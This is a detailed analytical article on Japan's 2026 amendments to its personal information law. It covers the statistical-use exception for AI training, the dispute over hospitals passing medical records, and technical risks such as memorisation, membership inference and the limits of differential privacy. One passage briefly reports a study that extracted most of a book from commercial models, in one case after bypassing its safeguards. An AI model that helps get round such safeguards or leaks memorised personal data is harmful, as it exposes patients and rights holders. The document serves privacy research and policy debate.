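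The amendments also remove face data from the opt-out system, which lets businesses pass on some personal data unless the person objects. Businesses would then need consent or another exception in the statute to pass on face data. The statistical-use exception appears to qualify, so they might still be able to pass it on for statistical use without consent. Uga welcomes the new protections because a person's face is unique and more or less permanent.

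A parent or other legal representative will normally give consent, receive notices and make requests on behalf of children under 16. The representative will be able to ask a business to stop using the child's data or passing it on, even if the business has acted lawfully, unless stopping would seriously disrupt its work. Businesses must also give priority to the child's best interests. The government chose 16 partly because it is the default age in European law, though member states may set it as low as 13.

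In the example, a parent could probably stop the retailer from passing on a 14-year-old's purchase records, which an adult customer could not do for their own records. This would work only if the parent learned of the transfer in time and the retailer knew which customers were children. Checking everyone's age could mean collecting identity documents from people buying shampoo.

The rule also relies on parents to act in their children's interests. The government told parliament that an abusive parent could still consent on a child's behalf unless a court had removed or suspended parental authority. Uga wants separate provisions for cases where the interests of parent and child conflict. He recalls that some local governments used to require the child's own consent as well as the representative's, and hopes the Commission will learn from them.

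### Whether the law abandons consent

Watanabe argues that the amendments keep the principle of consent, because the exception adds a tightly restricted route that is very open to scrutiny and leaves the ordinary rules in place. A company that wants data for marketing still needs consent to obtain it from another company. Opponents such as Ryo Koriyama's office feared that data would begin to circulate without the involvement of the people it describes.

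Watanabe is right about the law as a whole, but the opponents better describe what happens to the retailer's customers. The retailer normally had to ask for their consent, and they could refuse, but under the exception they have no say. The two companies take on all the new duties, and customers gain at most a notice.

The customers may still be safer in some ways. Someone who accepts broad terms of service may be agreeing to advertising, profiling and transfers to business partners, all of which the exception forbids. Strict limits on use could prevent harm at least as well as a consent box that people tick without reading, but they can't replace consent if its purpose is to let people decide what happens to information about them. The Commission leans towards treating consent as a way to prevent harm. In its January 2026 paper, it reconsidered when people should have a say, based on whether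 the use affects their rights and interests.

But the amendments are inconsistent on this point. People can withdraw their face data from a lawful system without showing that it has harmed them, which makes sense only if control matters in itself. Patients could reasonably ask why they have less control over their medical histories.

A compromise would have been to let people opt out, as patients can under the 2017 law on medical data. A developer could hardly offer this to everyone mentioned on the web, but the retailer could email its customers. The practical argument against asking people is therefore convincing for public web pages but much weaker for transfers by organisations already in touch with the people in their files. An opt-out might bias the data somewhat, but it usually leaves out far fewer people than asking everyone to opt in.

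### The rules the Commission still has to write

The Commission began preparing the detailed rules soon after the law passed. A draft plan for its work, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律の成立を受けた個人情報保護委員会の今後の取組(案)について* (2026), appeared on the government's e-Gov Data Portal on 3 August 2026. On 28 August the portal listed *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026), a draft outline of the matters that Cabinet orders, rules and other instruments must settle. Neither paper is a draft of the rules themselves.

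The Commission has to decide which activities count as statistical use, how a company shows that its results no longer correspond to individuals, and how much detail a public notice must contain. It also has to define when use is plainly not against someone's will. The government has promised to consult start-ups and others, and to publish guidelines with everyday examples and checklists. Both committees asked the Commission to hear from the public before it makes the rules.

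Watanabe advises companies to draw up their own checklists now from the government's answers in parliament and the committees' resolutions, then correct them once the Commission has published its guidelines. Long-term contracts with cloud providers and other contractors need attention first, because the amendments include no special transitional provision for them. The Commission must list the low-risk activities before the main parts of the law take effect, because without that list no AI project can meet the fifth part of the definition.

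## Whether a trained AI model counts as statistics

On 1 October 2026 the Commission's secretariat began work on that list with a paper on the coming rules, *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②*. The paper describes statistical use as making AI models or statistics that no longer correspond to particular people. A business that does this must prevent other uses and unlawful transfers, keep the data secure, stop anyone from restoring the original records, and delete data it no longer needs.

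The paper groups trained models with statistics, but only if the models no longer have any link to individuals. Statisticians have long checked tables of averages for such links. Checking a model with billions of parameters is much harder, and the answer depends on how the developer trained it and on what data.

### Why training looks like making statistics

People who want looser rules see training a language model as much like calculating an average. A researcher needs every person's reading to calculate the average blood pressure of a million people, but nobody can work back from the average to any one reading. A language model starts with random parameters. For each passage, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real word more likely. After billions of these adjustments, the parameters mostly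 reflect what many passages have in common, such as grammar or the usual symptoms of flu. Unlike a database, the model has no row for each person. If nobody uses the model to judge or contact the people in the training data, it is hard to see how training has hurt them.

This view had support in the government's study group on data use. Takagi (高木, 2025), a researcher at the national institute AIST, told the group in *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消* that the existing law over-regulated both data use and generative AI. The preamble to Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also treats statistics as a special case, describing them as aggregate results and stating that neither the results nor the underlying data should be used to support decisions about a particular person.

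A model's size also limits how much it can store. *How much do language models memorize?*, a 2025 paper by Morris and colleagues, estimated that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, Delphi-2M, the disease model trained on British volunteers, could hold about 20 bits for each person in its training data. Epic's Curiosity-0826-4B, with 4.3 billion parameters and 172 million patients, could hold about 90. Specifying one disease out of a thousand takes about ten bits, so Delphi-2M has room for perhaps two undated diagnoses per person, even if it learned no general patterns.

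These are averages, though, and a model may not spread its capacity evenly across patients. It could retain nothing specific about most of them and a lot about a few unusual ones.

### Which stages of development qualify

Miyake warns developers not to assume that everything they call AI development is statistical use. In its newsletter on generative AI, written while the bill was before parliament, it advises them to split the work into stages and check each one.

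| Stage | Probably statistical use | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| First training on broad data | Learning grammar, facts and general patterns from trillions of tokens | |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) | Adding general knowledge of a field such as medicine | Adapting the model to one person's tastes, behaviour or attributes |
| Learning from user feedback | Using anonymised ratings of how good the answers are | Learning what a particular user prefers |
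| Feeding in records at the time of use | | Looking up or pasting in personal information to answer a question |

The first stage of training fits the category of statistics best because the developer isn't trying to produce information about anyone. Fine-tuning and feedback may or may not count, depending on how the developer uses the data. Using ratings from thousands of people to make the model's answers clearer for everybody gives a general result, while using one customer's ratings to predict what that customer will like creates a profile.

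The last stage is different because the model's parameters don't change. A hospital assistant might find Mrs Tanaka's latest blood test in the patient files and give it to the model, which writes a summary for her doctor. The summary is about Mrs Tanaka, so this can't be statistics. The hospital can still do it if it has another legal basis, such as using its own files to treat her.

The test in all four cases is whether the output returns to an individual. This simple test becomes awkward for models built to make predictions about people. A developer can train a model on 400,000 medical histories, and a doctor can then use it to estimate one new patient's risk of a heart attack. The test can only work in medicine if the law separates training, which produces general parameters, from use, which produces information about an individual. Training on other people's records would then count as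 statistical use, and the hospital would follow the ordinary rules when it ran the model on its own patient.

Miyake seems to accept this for medicine, since it expects the exception to help hospitals supply data for medical-support AI. But it thinks a developer that reused its web data to build a model for credit checks or hiring would probably break the rules, partly because the developer's public notice would not have covered the new use. Miyake also objects that such models make inferences about individuals, but medical models do that too. A model that predicts missed loan payments is mathematically much the same as one that predicts heart attacks. If the Commission wants to allow one and forbid the other, it will have to rely on the harm each could do, because it can't distinguish them by their training.

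### The objection from expert witnesses

The lower house committee heard outside experts on 14 May 2026, and its upper house counterpart did so on 19 June. According to Watanabe, witnesses in both houses who wanted stronger protection objected that training a foundation model is not an anonymisation process. They argued that a model trained on personal information does not automatically stop being personal information when training ends. Someone might recover data from it or find out whose records the developer had used.

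Watanabe does not name these witnesses, but *「統計特例」に懸念の声*, an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (しんぶん赤旗, 2026), names the four who testified on 19 June. Tomohiro Kuroda, a professor at Kyoto University Hospital, and Chisako Gono, secretary-general of a national federation of consumer groups, criticised the bill. Tatsuhiko Inatani, another Kyoto professor, supported it but said that data can't circulate without a basis of trust. Tomoya Ishikawa, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, did not think the bill's new fines would discourage companies from using data. The article does not attribute the point about anonymisation to any of them, though it reports that both critics feared weaker protection for patients or consumers.

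The objection rests on two things that can happen to training data, and they carry different risks.

### Memorisation

Suppose a hospital's files contain thousands of notes about diabetes and one about a fisherman in Aomori with a rare muscle disease. A model can get better at predicting the diabetes notes by learning the patterns they share. No general pattern predicts the details of the fisherman's note, so the model can get better at predicting them only by encoding them in its parameters.

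Training on the note once may leave little trace in the model. But hospital software often copies old notes into new letters, and if the fisherman's note appears 40 times in the files, the training program adjusts the parameters 40 times to make the model more likely to reproduce it. The model may then continue the note word for word when someone supplies the beginning, which researchers call memorisation. Carlini and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the opening the user supplies.

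People with rare conditions or unusual histories are therefore at greater risk. Removing the name from the fisherman's note would help, but his job, prefecture and disease might be enough for a neighbour to recognise him. The developer could also reduce the risk by deleting duplicate notes before training.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The person doing it already has the record, or something close to it, and so learns nothing new about its contents. They compare how well the model predicts the record with how well it would probably do without having been trained on that record. If the actual prediction is much better, the record was probably in the training data.

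The harm in revealing that someone's record was in the training data depends on whose records were used. If a developer trained a model only on the records of an HIV clinic's patients, anyone who shows that a man's record was among them learns his diagnosis. If the developer used the records of everyone in Japan with health insurance, showing that his was included would reveal almost nothing.

### What recent studies found

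The evidence for large general models is fairly reassuring on membership, meaning whether someone can tell that a given passage was in the training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues tested this on models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, which they trained on web text. They also trained many comparison models, which makes the test stronger but far too expensive for most people. In realistic conditions the test's AUC stayed below 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Many of the verdicts on single passages were no better than chance, because they could change if the researchers repeated the training with different random choices.

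Large models can still store long passages exactly. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that they had got four commercial models to reproduce parts of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. They got 95.8% of the book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without any bypass, they got 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Developers have since replaced all four models. Unlike a patient's file, a bestseller appears on the web in many copies and extracts, so the study is better evidence that models can store exact text than that they usually store private text.

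The results for medical data are more worrying. In the 2025 paper *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, Dar and colleagues trained models on several collections of scans and X-rays to generate artificial medical images, then used software to look for near-copies of real patients' images in the output. The models had memorised about 37% of the patients' data, and about 69% of the artificial images were copies of real ones. Smaller models and larger collections reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it.

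Language models also memorise medical text. In the 2025 paper *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li and colleagues tested models that developers had adapted to medicine in different ways, including fine-tuning on more than 13,000 hospital records from the Yale New Haven health system. They found memorisation in every setting, at higher rates than other researchers had reported for general text. The models memorised some useful material, such as clinical guidelines, but also sensitive details from patients' records.

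The medical studies used much smaller datasets than the web-scale study, which probably explains much of the difference. Training repeatedly on a few thousand records gives a model more chance to memorize each one, and a Japanese company would probably adapt an existing model for a hospital this way. The training that lawyers consider safest is therefore also the safest technically, but fine-tuning a model on "general medical knowledge" could formally pass Miyake's test and still leave patients' details in the parameters.

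### The government's reply

The government told parliament that the exception requires a business to process personal information until the result is no longer about any individual. Watanabe reports that this makes the result more general than pseudonymised or even anonymised data. The government concluded that the risk of re-identification or leaks was very low. It also promised rules to prevent anyone from restoring the original data, and said that someone who did so improperly would be acquiring personal information unlawfully under existing law.

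This fairly describes what the law requires, but the witnesses argued that training might not achieve it. A table of averages is more general than an anonymised medical record, which still describes one person. But a model that can reproduce a patient's note contains something less general than an anonymised record, even if the rest of its parameters are general and the model is called statistics.

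The evidence supports the government's "very low" assessment of the risk for large models trained in a single pass over broad, carefully cleaned data, at least for people whose information appears only a few times. It does not support that assessment for models trained repeatedly on small collections of medical records or scans, even though the case for the exception is strongest for these uses.

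Timing is also a problem, because the developer trains the model only after a hospital has decided whether it may send its records. If tests later show that the model has memorised patients' notes, it falls outside the definition the hospital relied on. The Commission's October paper may reduce this problem by making a business's arrangements part of the assessment, since others can check those in advance. But the paper also requires a result without links to individuals, and nobody can be sure of that until the model exists.

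Memorisation could cause legal trouble for the developer too. The exception does not let a developer pass the records to another company for further training. Miyake thinks the same limit may sometimes apply to selling or licensing the trained model, depending on how much of the original data remains in the model and whether anyone could recover it. If a company found a patient's file in an open-weight model it had already published, it could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

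A ban on restoring data will deter hospitals and respectable companies, but it is less useful against someone who downloads a model anonymously and never publishes what they find. The upper house committee, which evidently wanted more than a promise, asked the government to take full account of the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. It also asked the Commission to make statistical use of sensitive information a priority for supervision. Public notices might help outsiders find models worth testing. In October, *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft rules would put each data-sharing deal on a single web page that names both parties and that search engines can index.

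### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered the same question in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It decided that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must look at each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set or obtain it, even by accident, through ordinary questions. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get that data.

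The Board also expects a developer to be able to show how it chose and cleaned its data, what it did in training to limit memorisation, and how the model performed in tests such as membership inference and attempts to reconstruct the data. If the developer can't document this, the regulator may conclude that the model has not been shown to be anonymous.

Not all Europeans started from this position. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because it breaks text into fragments and keeps only the mathematical relations between them. On this view, a developer could still break the law while training a model, but having the finished model would not by itself count as handling personal data. Hamburg's argument is close to the Japanese case for treating models as statistics. The authority is right about how models store information,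 but this does not seem enough to show that they store no personal data, since a compressed file also contains no readable words and can still reproduce a whole document.

Japan's standard and the Board's may end up similar. Both require that no link to individuals remain, and the Japanese rules will add specific steps to prevent recovery. The main difference so far is that Europe's regulators expect the developer to show that its model is anonymous, whereas Japan's government told parliament that the risk was very low before it had written the rules or described any tests.

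### Technologies that limit the risk

Members of parliament and witnesses put much of their hope in privacy-enhancing technologies. Watanabe describes the main ones and recommends combining them at several stages, from before a transfer to after the model is in use. But they protect against different risks, and several do not address the information a finished model retains.

| Technology | How it works | What it leaves open |
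|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise, so that one record makes little difference to the result | The result is less accurate |
| Federated learning | Each hospital trains the model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the parameters | The changes can reveal data, and the final model can memorise it |
| Computing on encrypted data | The computer processes the data without decrypting it | The final model can memorise just as much |
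| Synthetic data | A model generates artificial records that resemble the real ones | Some artificial records may be copies |
| Filtering | Software blocks personal details in prompts or answers | The details stay in the model, and users of an open-weight model can remove the filter |
| Unlearning | The developer tries to make a trained model forget certain data | It is hard to prove that the data has gone |

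Federated learning could make part of the exception unnecessary. If the records never leave the hospital, there may be no transfer of personal data that needs the patients' consent. The hospital must still use the records only for its stated purposes, and someone would have to check what the parameter changes reveal. The method would suit Japan's hospitals fairly well if their records were in compatible formats, but many hospitals' records are not.

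A simpler protection is to delete what the developer doesn't need. The government refused to make hospitals remove every name before a transfer, because many records are free text and hard to clean. But it told parliament that handing over names would be unlawful if the project plainly didn't need them and deleting them was easy. The Commission's October paper has a similar rule for high-risk data in general. It also recommends that the two parties agree on which items the developer needs and record their agreement.

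Nothing yet requires developers to use the more advanced methods. The government said Japan was technically strong in them, and that the Commission would study how well they work and how to encourage businesses to adopt them. Committees in both houses asked for suitable incentives. An industry is already prepared to supply the methods. 竹之内 (2025), in *PETs(Privacy Enhancing Technologies)のご紹介*, introduced them to a forum at the Financial Services Agency on behalf of a trade association founded in 2022. The association's chair is the chief executive of Acompany, a privacy-technology business, and its advisers include Takafumi Ochiai, the lawyer who sat on the government's study group. The association has a commercial interest in the subject, though its technical advice may still be sound.

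### What differential privacy guarantees

Of these methods, differential privacy is the one that comes with a mathematical limit on what a finished model can reveal about a record. Imagine two sets of training data, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. Let M be the training process, which involves some randomness, and let S be any group of possible resulting models. The process is differentially private if, whichever of the two sets is D,

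Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can't change the probability of any outcome by much. The number ε (epsilon) limits this change, and a smaller value means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit, and developers try to keep it negligible.

Suppose an outcome would have a 1% chance if a patient's record were left out. With a strict setting of ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including the record can raise the chance to at most about 1.1%. With a loose setting of ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula's upper limit is about 22,000%, which has no effect because a chance can't exceed 100%.

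The same numbers apply to membership inference. Suppose someone initially thinks a record is equally likely to be in the training data or not. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise their confidence to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% at the strict setting and 99.995% at the loose one. A loose setting therefore guarantees very little, though it may still protect people in practice because known attacks often fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

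To train a model this way, a developer limits how much any one example can change the parameters, then adds noise to each adjustment. This hides details specific to one example while preserving patterns that many examples share. It also slows learning, so the developer needs more data and computing power to reach the same quality.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, shows how much performance a model can lose with this kind of training. Google trained it from scratch with ε no higher than 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. When researchers at Google gave it the openings of passages from its training data, they found no detectable memorisation. But VaultGemma answered only about 11% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size. On a test of choosing sensible endings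 for short passages, VaultGemma scored 39% and Gemma 3 1B scored 62%. The comparison is slightly unfair because Gemma 3 1B had also learned from a larger model. Google judged that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Trivia is a hard test for such a model because it requires remembering rare facts, which the noise prevents. A medical model that needs only common patterns might lose less accuracy. It would do worst on rare diseases, where doctors probably need the most help.

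VaultGemma's guarantee also covers a single passage of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. At ε = 2, someone who was unsure whether a passage was in the data could become at most 88% confident. A hospital patient's history may fill several passages, and the guarantee weakens with each one. For a patient whose records fill five, ε rises to 10, the loose setting in the example above. A developer using Japanese hospital records would need a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together, which normally means more noise and lower accuracy. A rule that told companies to use differential privacy without specifying ε and what counts as one record would therefore guarantee very little.

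Even a strict setting can't prevent a harm that doesn't depend on memorisation. If a model learns from other people's records that a certain pattern of prescriptions usually means early dementia, an insurer that knows a woman's prescriptions could use it to infer her condition, whether or not her own record was in the training data. The upper house committee raised this risk of inferring sensitive facts, and only limits on how companies use a finished model can address it.

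## The dispute over medical records

The debate in both houses centred on medical records. The main question was what a hospital could send to a company before any training began.

### The answers of 12 May

On 12 May 2026 an opposition member of the lower house committee, from the Centrist Reform Alliance, asked the government about unpublished medical histories. The member feared that hospitals could give these to the national government, local governments, companies and sole traders as raw data, with names and addresses, without the patients' consent. According to Watanabe's account of the debate, the government confirmed that the bill allowed this if the recipient used the data only for statistical purposes.

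Anyone who read the bill closely could have worked this out, but opponents could now cite the government's own answer. The member had asked what a recipient could receive, but the government stressed the limits on what the recipient could produce from the records.

### What a hospital would have to remove

Suppose a developer in Osaka wants to train a model to spot pancreatic cancer earlier. It asks a hospital for scans of 20,000 patients taken over several years, along with the doctors' notes. The hospital can refuse. If it agrees, the two publish their notices and sign the agreement. Someone must then decide how to handle the patients' names.

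Matsumoto used a similar example in parliament: scans that track pancreatic cancer over time. He said that names were unnecessary and that the government would ask for other clearly unnecessary details to be removed beforehand. He was right about the names. The developer needs to know that two scans taken a year apart show the same person, but a code number can link them as well as a name can.

Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance therefore asked repeatedly for a rule requiring names and addresses to be removed from medical histories before any transfer. Matsumoto refused. He said removal was easy when the data was structured, with each name in its own field, but much of the data was not. He argued that requiring removal from every record in advance would put a heavy burden on hospitals.

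The law relies instead on the word "necessary". A hospital may pass on data only if the developer needs to handle it for statistical use. On the government's reading, a hospital breaks this condition if it carelessly hands over names that the project plainly doesn't need and that it could easily delete. The transfer is then unlawful. The Commission's October paper turns this into a test with three parts, and a hospital may not send an item that meets all of them:

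- The item carries a high risk of harm to people's rights.
- The statistical work does not need it.
- Removing it is not technically difficult.

The scans are the easy case because the image file normally stores the patient's name in a separate field, which the hospital has to delete. The same is true of a table of blood tests.

Identifying details are harder to remove from doctors' notes. A doctor may have typed that Mrs Sato's brother, who taught at a named primary school, died of the same disease. The developer doesn't need to know who she is, but finding every such remark in the notes of 20,000 patients is difficult. If it is difficult enough, the third part of the test fails and the hospital may send the notes with names still in them. The rule therefore protects notes less than other records, even though notes tend to reveal more.

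Much depends on what the Commission means by "technically difficult". Matsumoto argued partly from the burden on hospitals, but the Commission's wording is about technology. Software, including language models, can already find most names in ordinary text, so hospitals would have little excuse for not trying. The Commission could reasonably expect them to use such software, while accepting that it will miss some names.

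The hospital has to remove plainly unneeded items before the transfer, and the government said the Commission's rules would require the developer to delete other unneeded items as it goes along. A member from the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed guidelines specifically for medicine that would include this division of labour and recommend privacy-enhancing technologies.

Watanabe expects the rules and guidelines to push companies to remove names from sensitive records, or otherwise protect them, before training on them. He points out that the Commission asked much the same of OpenAI in 2023, and he advises companies not to plan on handling raw records at all. If he is right, transfers of named records will be much rarer than the answers of 12 May suggested, but much of that protection for patients would come from guidance rather than the statute.

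### The duty of confidentiality

Under Japan's Penal Code, a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without good reason commits an offence. A Centrist Reform Alliance member asked how the bill's exception fitted with this rule. A parliamentary secretary at the health ministry replied that using the exception would not by itself make a disclosure lawful. That would depend on all the circumstances, including whether the disclosure was appropriate. Following the bill's conditions, such as the public notice, the written agreement and the security measures, would count in the hospital's favour, but only as one factor.

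The Osaka hospital would probably be safe if it removed the names from its scans, removed identifying details from the notes as well as it could, and chose a developer with good security. A hospital that sent named psychiatric notes to a sole trader building a general chatbot would be in a much weaker position, even if it had published the notice and signed the agreement. Many real requests will fall between these two cases, and a cautious hospital may refuse them.

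In its resolution, which the Commission reprinted in October, the upper house committee asked the government for revised medical guidelines that explain how the exception relates to doctors' confidentiality and to the ethical guidelines for medical research on people. Ochiai mentions a document the government could build on, the health ministry's September 2024 guidelines on using medical data to develop AI, which include procedures for pseudonymising records. The Commission has left its own guidelines on the new law for later meetings.

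### The medical profession's objections

The Japan Medical Association, the country's main doctors' organisation, objected more than a year before the bill existed. The Commission began publishing its ideas for the exception in February 2025, and the association replied on 14 March with *「個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方（案）について」に対する意見書* (日本医師会, 2025), an opinion it later resubmitted to a Cabinet Office panel on health data.

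The association compared the proposal with the rules for treating patients. A doctor must confirm a patient's identity and get consent to see their past records on the national system, even to treat that patient. The association thought it inconsistent that a company could receive named records for its own project without asking the patients. A defender of the bill could reply that the doctor is looking at one person, while the company is looking for general patterns. This is a real difference, but the company's staff could still open a named patient's file.

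The association also asked who would check that a company's results no longer corresponded to individuals, and who would be responsible if they did. It wrote that some of the businesses that could receive records did not understand privacy or security well enough, and that giving them sensitive information on the basis of a public notice was "extremely dangerous". The government has since answered part of this in the October paper, which makes suitable security arrangements part of the definition of statistical use. Many one-person businesses would find that requirement hard to meet, but nobody has to inspect the arrangements before the records arrive.

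The doctors also worried about trust. In slides from September 2025, Kimiyuki Nagashima, an executive board member of the association, predicted that the Commission's plan would greatly hinder the use of medical data. He said errors in linking people to their insurance records had been the main reason for the slow take-up of Japan's digital health insurance card. He wanted the government to make data more usable while strengthening privacy and security.

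The association has an interest in this dispute. Nagashima is also a director of an affiliated foundation, J-MIMO, which collects medical records under a separate law and would lose some of its advantage if developers could get records directly from hospitals. His prediction about trust is still plausible, and people with no obvious stake in J-MIMO made it too.

Tomohiro Kuroda, a professor at Kyoto University Hospital, testified in the upper house. Shimbun Akahata reports that he saw no advantage in the exception and thought it would make patients, hospitals and foreign research institutions distrustful. He said that, as a hospital, they would be too frightened to provide patient data. Akahata belongs to a party that opposed the bill, but Kuroda's remark is still important evidence because the exception produces no medical data unless hospitals choose to use it.

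The Japan Federation of Democratic Medical Institutions (全日本民主医療機関連合会, 2026), known as Min-iren, called for an early revision of the law three days after it passed. In its statement, *改定個人情報保護法の成立に強い懸念を表明し早急な見直しを求めます*, it pointed out that medical and genetic information can affect a patient's family as well as the patient. It feared that people who doubted their records were safe might put off treatment or refuse to take part in research. It also feared that companies would profile people, leading to discrimination in jobs, insurance, education and lending. The exception forbids using the data this way, so the fear is that companies will break the rules undetected.

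Min-iren also argued that people have a constitutional right to control information about themselves, and that the executive should not be able to weaken it. The objection to executive power is only partly fair, because parliament itself passed the exception, though it left the Commission to decide which activities qualify.

### Nagatsuma's attack on the minister

Akira Nagatsuma of the Centrist Reform Alliance questioned Matsumoto in the lower house's Cabinet committee on 27 May, the day after the house passed the bill. The monthly magazine FACTA (2026) reports in *「個情法」改悪* that Nagatsuma accused the minister of doing whatever businesses told him. He said this cast doubt on Matsumoto's position as the minister responsible for the Commission.

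Matsumoto did have conflicting roles, since he promoted the use of data while answering in parliament for the body that protects it. The history of the bill also gives Nagatsuma's charge some support. The Medical Association complained that the Commission should have talked to the people affected before publishing its plan, and called its approach extremely regrettable. However, the Commission published its thinking more than a year before the Cabinet approved the bill. Matsumoto also defended the "necessary" condition, which restricts businesses, and a minister who simply obeyed them would have had little reason to do that.

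### Whether the general law is now looser than the special one

Japan already had a law for medical data, the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act of 2017, under which government-certified operators collect hospital records and prepare them for research. Centrist Reform Alliance members complained of a "reversal" because the new exception would let companies without certification receive the records directly. The general law would then be looser than the 2017 act for the most sensitive data.

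| | Special medical data law | Statistical-use exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive named records | Certified operators | Any business or public body that meets the conditions |
| What a patient can do | Opt out | No general right to refuse |
| Review of each project | By the operator's review committee | No outside review required |
| What an AI developer receives | Processed records that do not identify patients | The hospital's records, minus names that are plainly unneeded and easy to remove |

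The government replied that the two laws have different purposes. The personal information law applies to every industry, and its new exception covers only statistical use. It argued that adding certification would restrict who could enter and defeat the aim of getting more people to use data.

This explains why the government chose the looser design, but doesn't refute the claim that it is looser. The reply has some merit on results, since researchers under the special law can study individual patients' records without names, whereas the exception allows only general findings to come out. But the critics are right about who may hold a named record in the meantime.

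The special law's figures help show how much certification limits the use of medical records. According to Nagashima's slides, 158 hospitals and local governments were supplying the three certified operators by July 2025, in a country with roughly 8,000 hospitals. J-MIMO lists 13 completed or approved projects. Nine were for companies, and at least two involved AI, one for a health-prediction service and one using generative AI. So the special law can support AI development, but on a small scale.

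The same slides weaken the case for leaving patients out of the decision. Only about 0.1% of patients had opted out of J-MIMO's collection of roughly 2.25 million people's records. Some of the others probably never noticed that they could, but if refusals are this rare, giving patients the same choice under the exception would hardly reduce the data. It would add some work for hospitals, which would have to inform patients and record refusals.

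The Medical Association would rather improve the special law than bypass it. In *医療等情報の利活用に関する制度枠組みのイメージ案に対する意見*, Nagashima (長島, 2025) proposed adding more data to the certified collections, connecting them step by step with public databases and making the opt-out procedure less laborious. He opposed having the state gather all the data in one place, because a single leak could expose a huge number of people.

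The government may still change the special rules for health. Its Cabinet Office panel has been designing a system modelled on the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health records, and aims to have any necessary bill ready for parliament's 2027 ordinary session. In *医療等情報の利活用の在り方に関する意見書*, the Japan Federation of Bar Associations (日本弁護士連合会, 2026) asks for two other laws first. One would set out patients' rights, and the other would protect medical privacy and state that the protection of personal information is a fundamental human right. The upper house committee asked the government to respect any separate provisions in other laws. Before the exception takes effect, a health data law passed in 2027 could therefore change what the Osaka hospital may do.

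### Support from medicine and research

Many people in medicine wanted to make more use of patient records, and some wanted to stop relying on consent. The Cabinet Office panel's summary of its first five meetings (内閣府, 2025) records one speaker's view that Japan should replace the principle of consent with a review of each proposed use. The speaker argued that this could protect patients better, save hospitals work and produce more research. But the proposal included strict review by a dedicated body and a secure place to analyse the data, whereas the statistical-use exception drops consent without requiring either.

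A presentation for the Tokyo Foundation (東京財団, 2026), *次の「有事」にどう備えるか*, welcomed the 2026 amendments as a first step towards preparing for emergencies. Japan has special rules on sharing data in epidemics and natural disasters, but in other emergencies hospitals must follow the general privacy law. Under the old wording, a hospital in such an emergency had to show, for example, that it had no contact details for its patients, or that tracing them would be enormously expensive and there was no time. This argument, like the complaint about pandemics, supports the new "reasonable grounds" wording but does little to help the Osaka developer.

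The Japanese Medical Science Federation, which represents the country's medical societies, and the Japan Association for Medical Informatics warned against passing the bill as it stood. They wrote to the Commission's chair on 18 June, while the upper house was considering the bill. Both organisations want more research with patient data, so they might have seemed natural supporters of the exception. Their letter is 日本医学会連合's *２０２６年 個人情報保護法改正案「統計・AI 例外（第 30 条の 2 第 5 項）」を懸念する意見書* (2026).

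They argued that data science depends on the trust of the people whose data it uses, which researchers had spent years building. They cited Australia's national health record in 2019 and England's National Health Service in 2021 as cases where haste had damaged that trust. In England, the government had to postpone a plan to collect family doctors' records after a public outcry.

Their main practical complaint was that nobody would assess in advance whether a developer could keep the records safe. Ministers had left that judgement to the hospital and relied on the threat of a fine as the safeguard. The Osaka hospital would have to judge a software company's security, which hospitals are not good at, and a fine would come too late for patients whose records had already leaked.

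The federation also worried about how the law would affect data transfers from Europe. The EU allows personal data to flow fairly freely to countries whose laws it considers about as protective as its own, and Japan had tightened its rules for academic research in an earlier reform partly to qualify. European law has its own exception for statistics, but it requires researchers to use no more data than they need. If the EU decided that Japan had fallen below its standard, Japanese researchers could lose access to European data, which would harm the field the law was meant to help. Committees in both houses of parliament asked the government to keep the law consistent with Europe's.

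The two societies asked for the law to limit what hospitals send to the minimum a project needs, which they thought would routinely remove names. They also wanted recipients to have a legal duty to keep the data safe, and suggested certifying recipients or requiring privacy-enhancing technologies. The "necessary" condition partly meets the first request. On the second, the Commission's October paper lists security duties that the statute itself places on recipients. The societies and Kuroda therefore seem to have overstated the gap in the law, though their point about checking recipients beforehand still stands.

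### The rejected amendment

Before it passed the bill on 8 July, the upper house committee rejected an amendment that would have taken sensitive personal information out of the exception. Shimbun Akahata's *個人情報保護法改定案が可決* (2026) lists how the parties voted on the bill but does not mention the amendment or its sponsor. The sponsor was very probably one of the bill's opponents on the committee, and the majority that passed the bill presumably voted down the amendment too.

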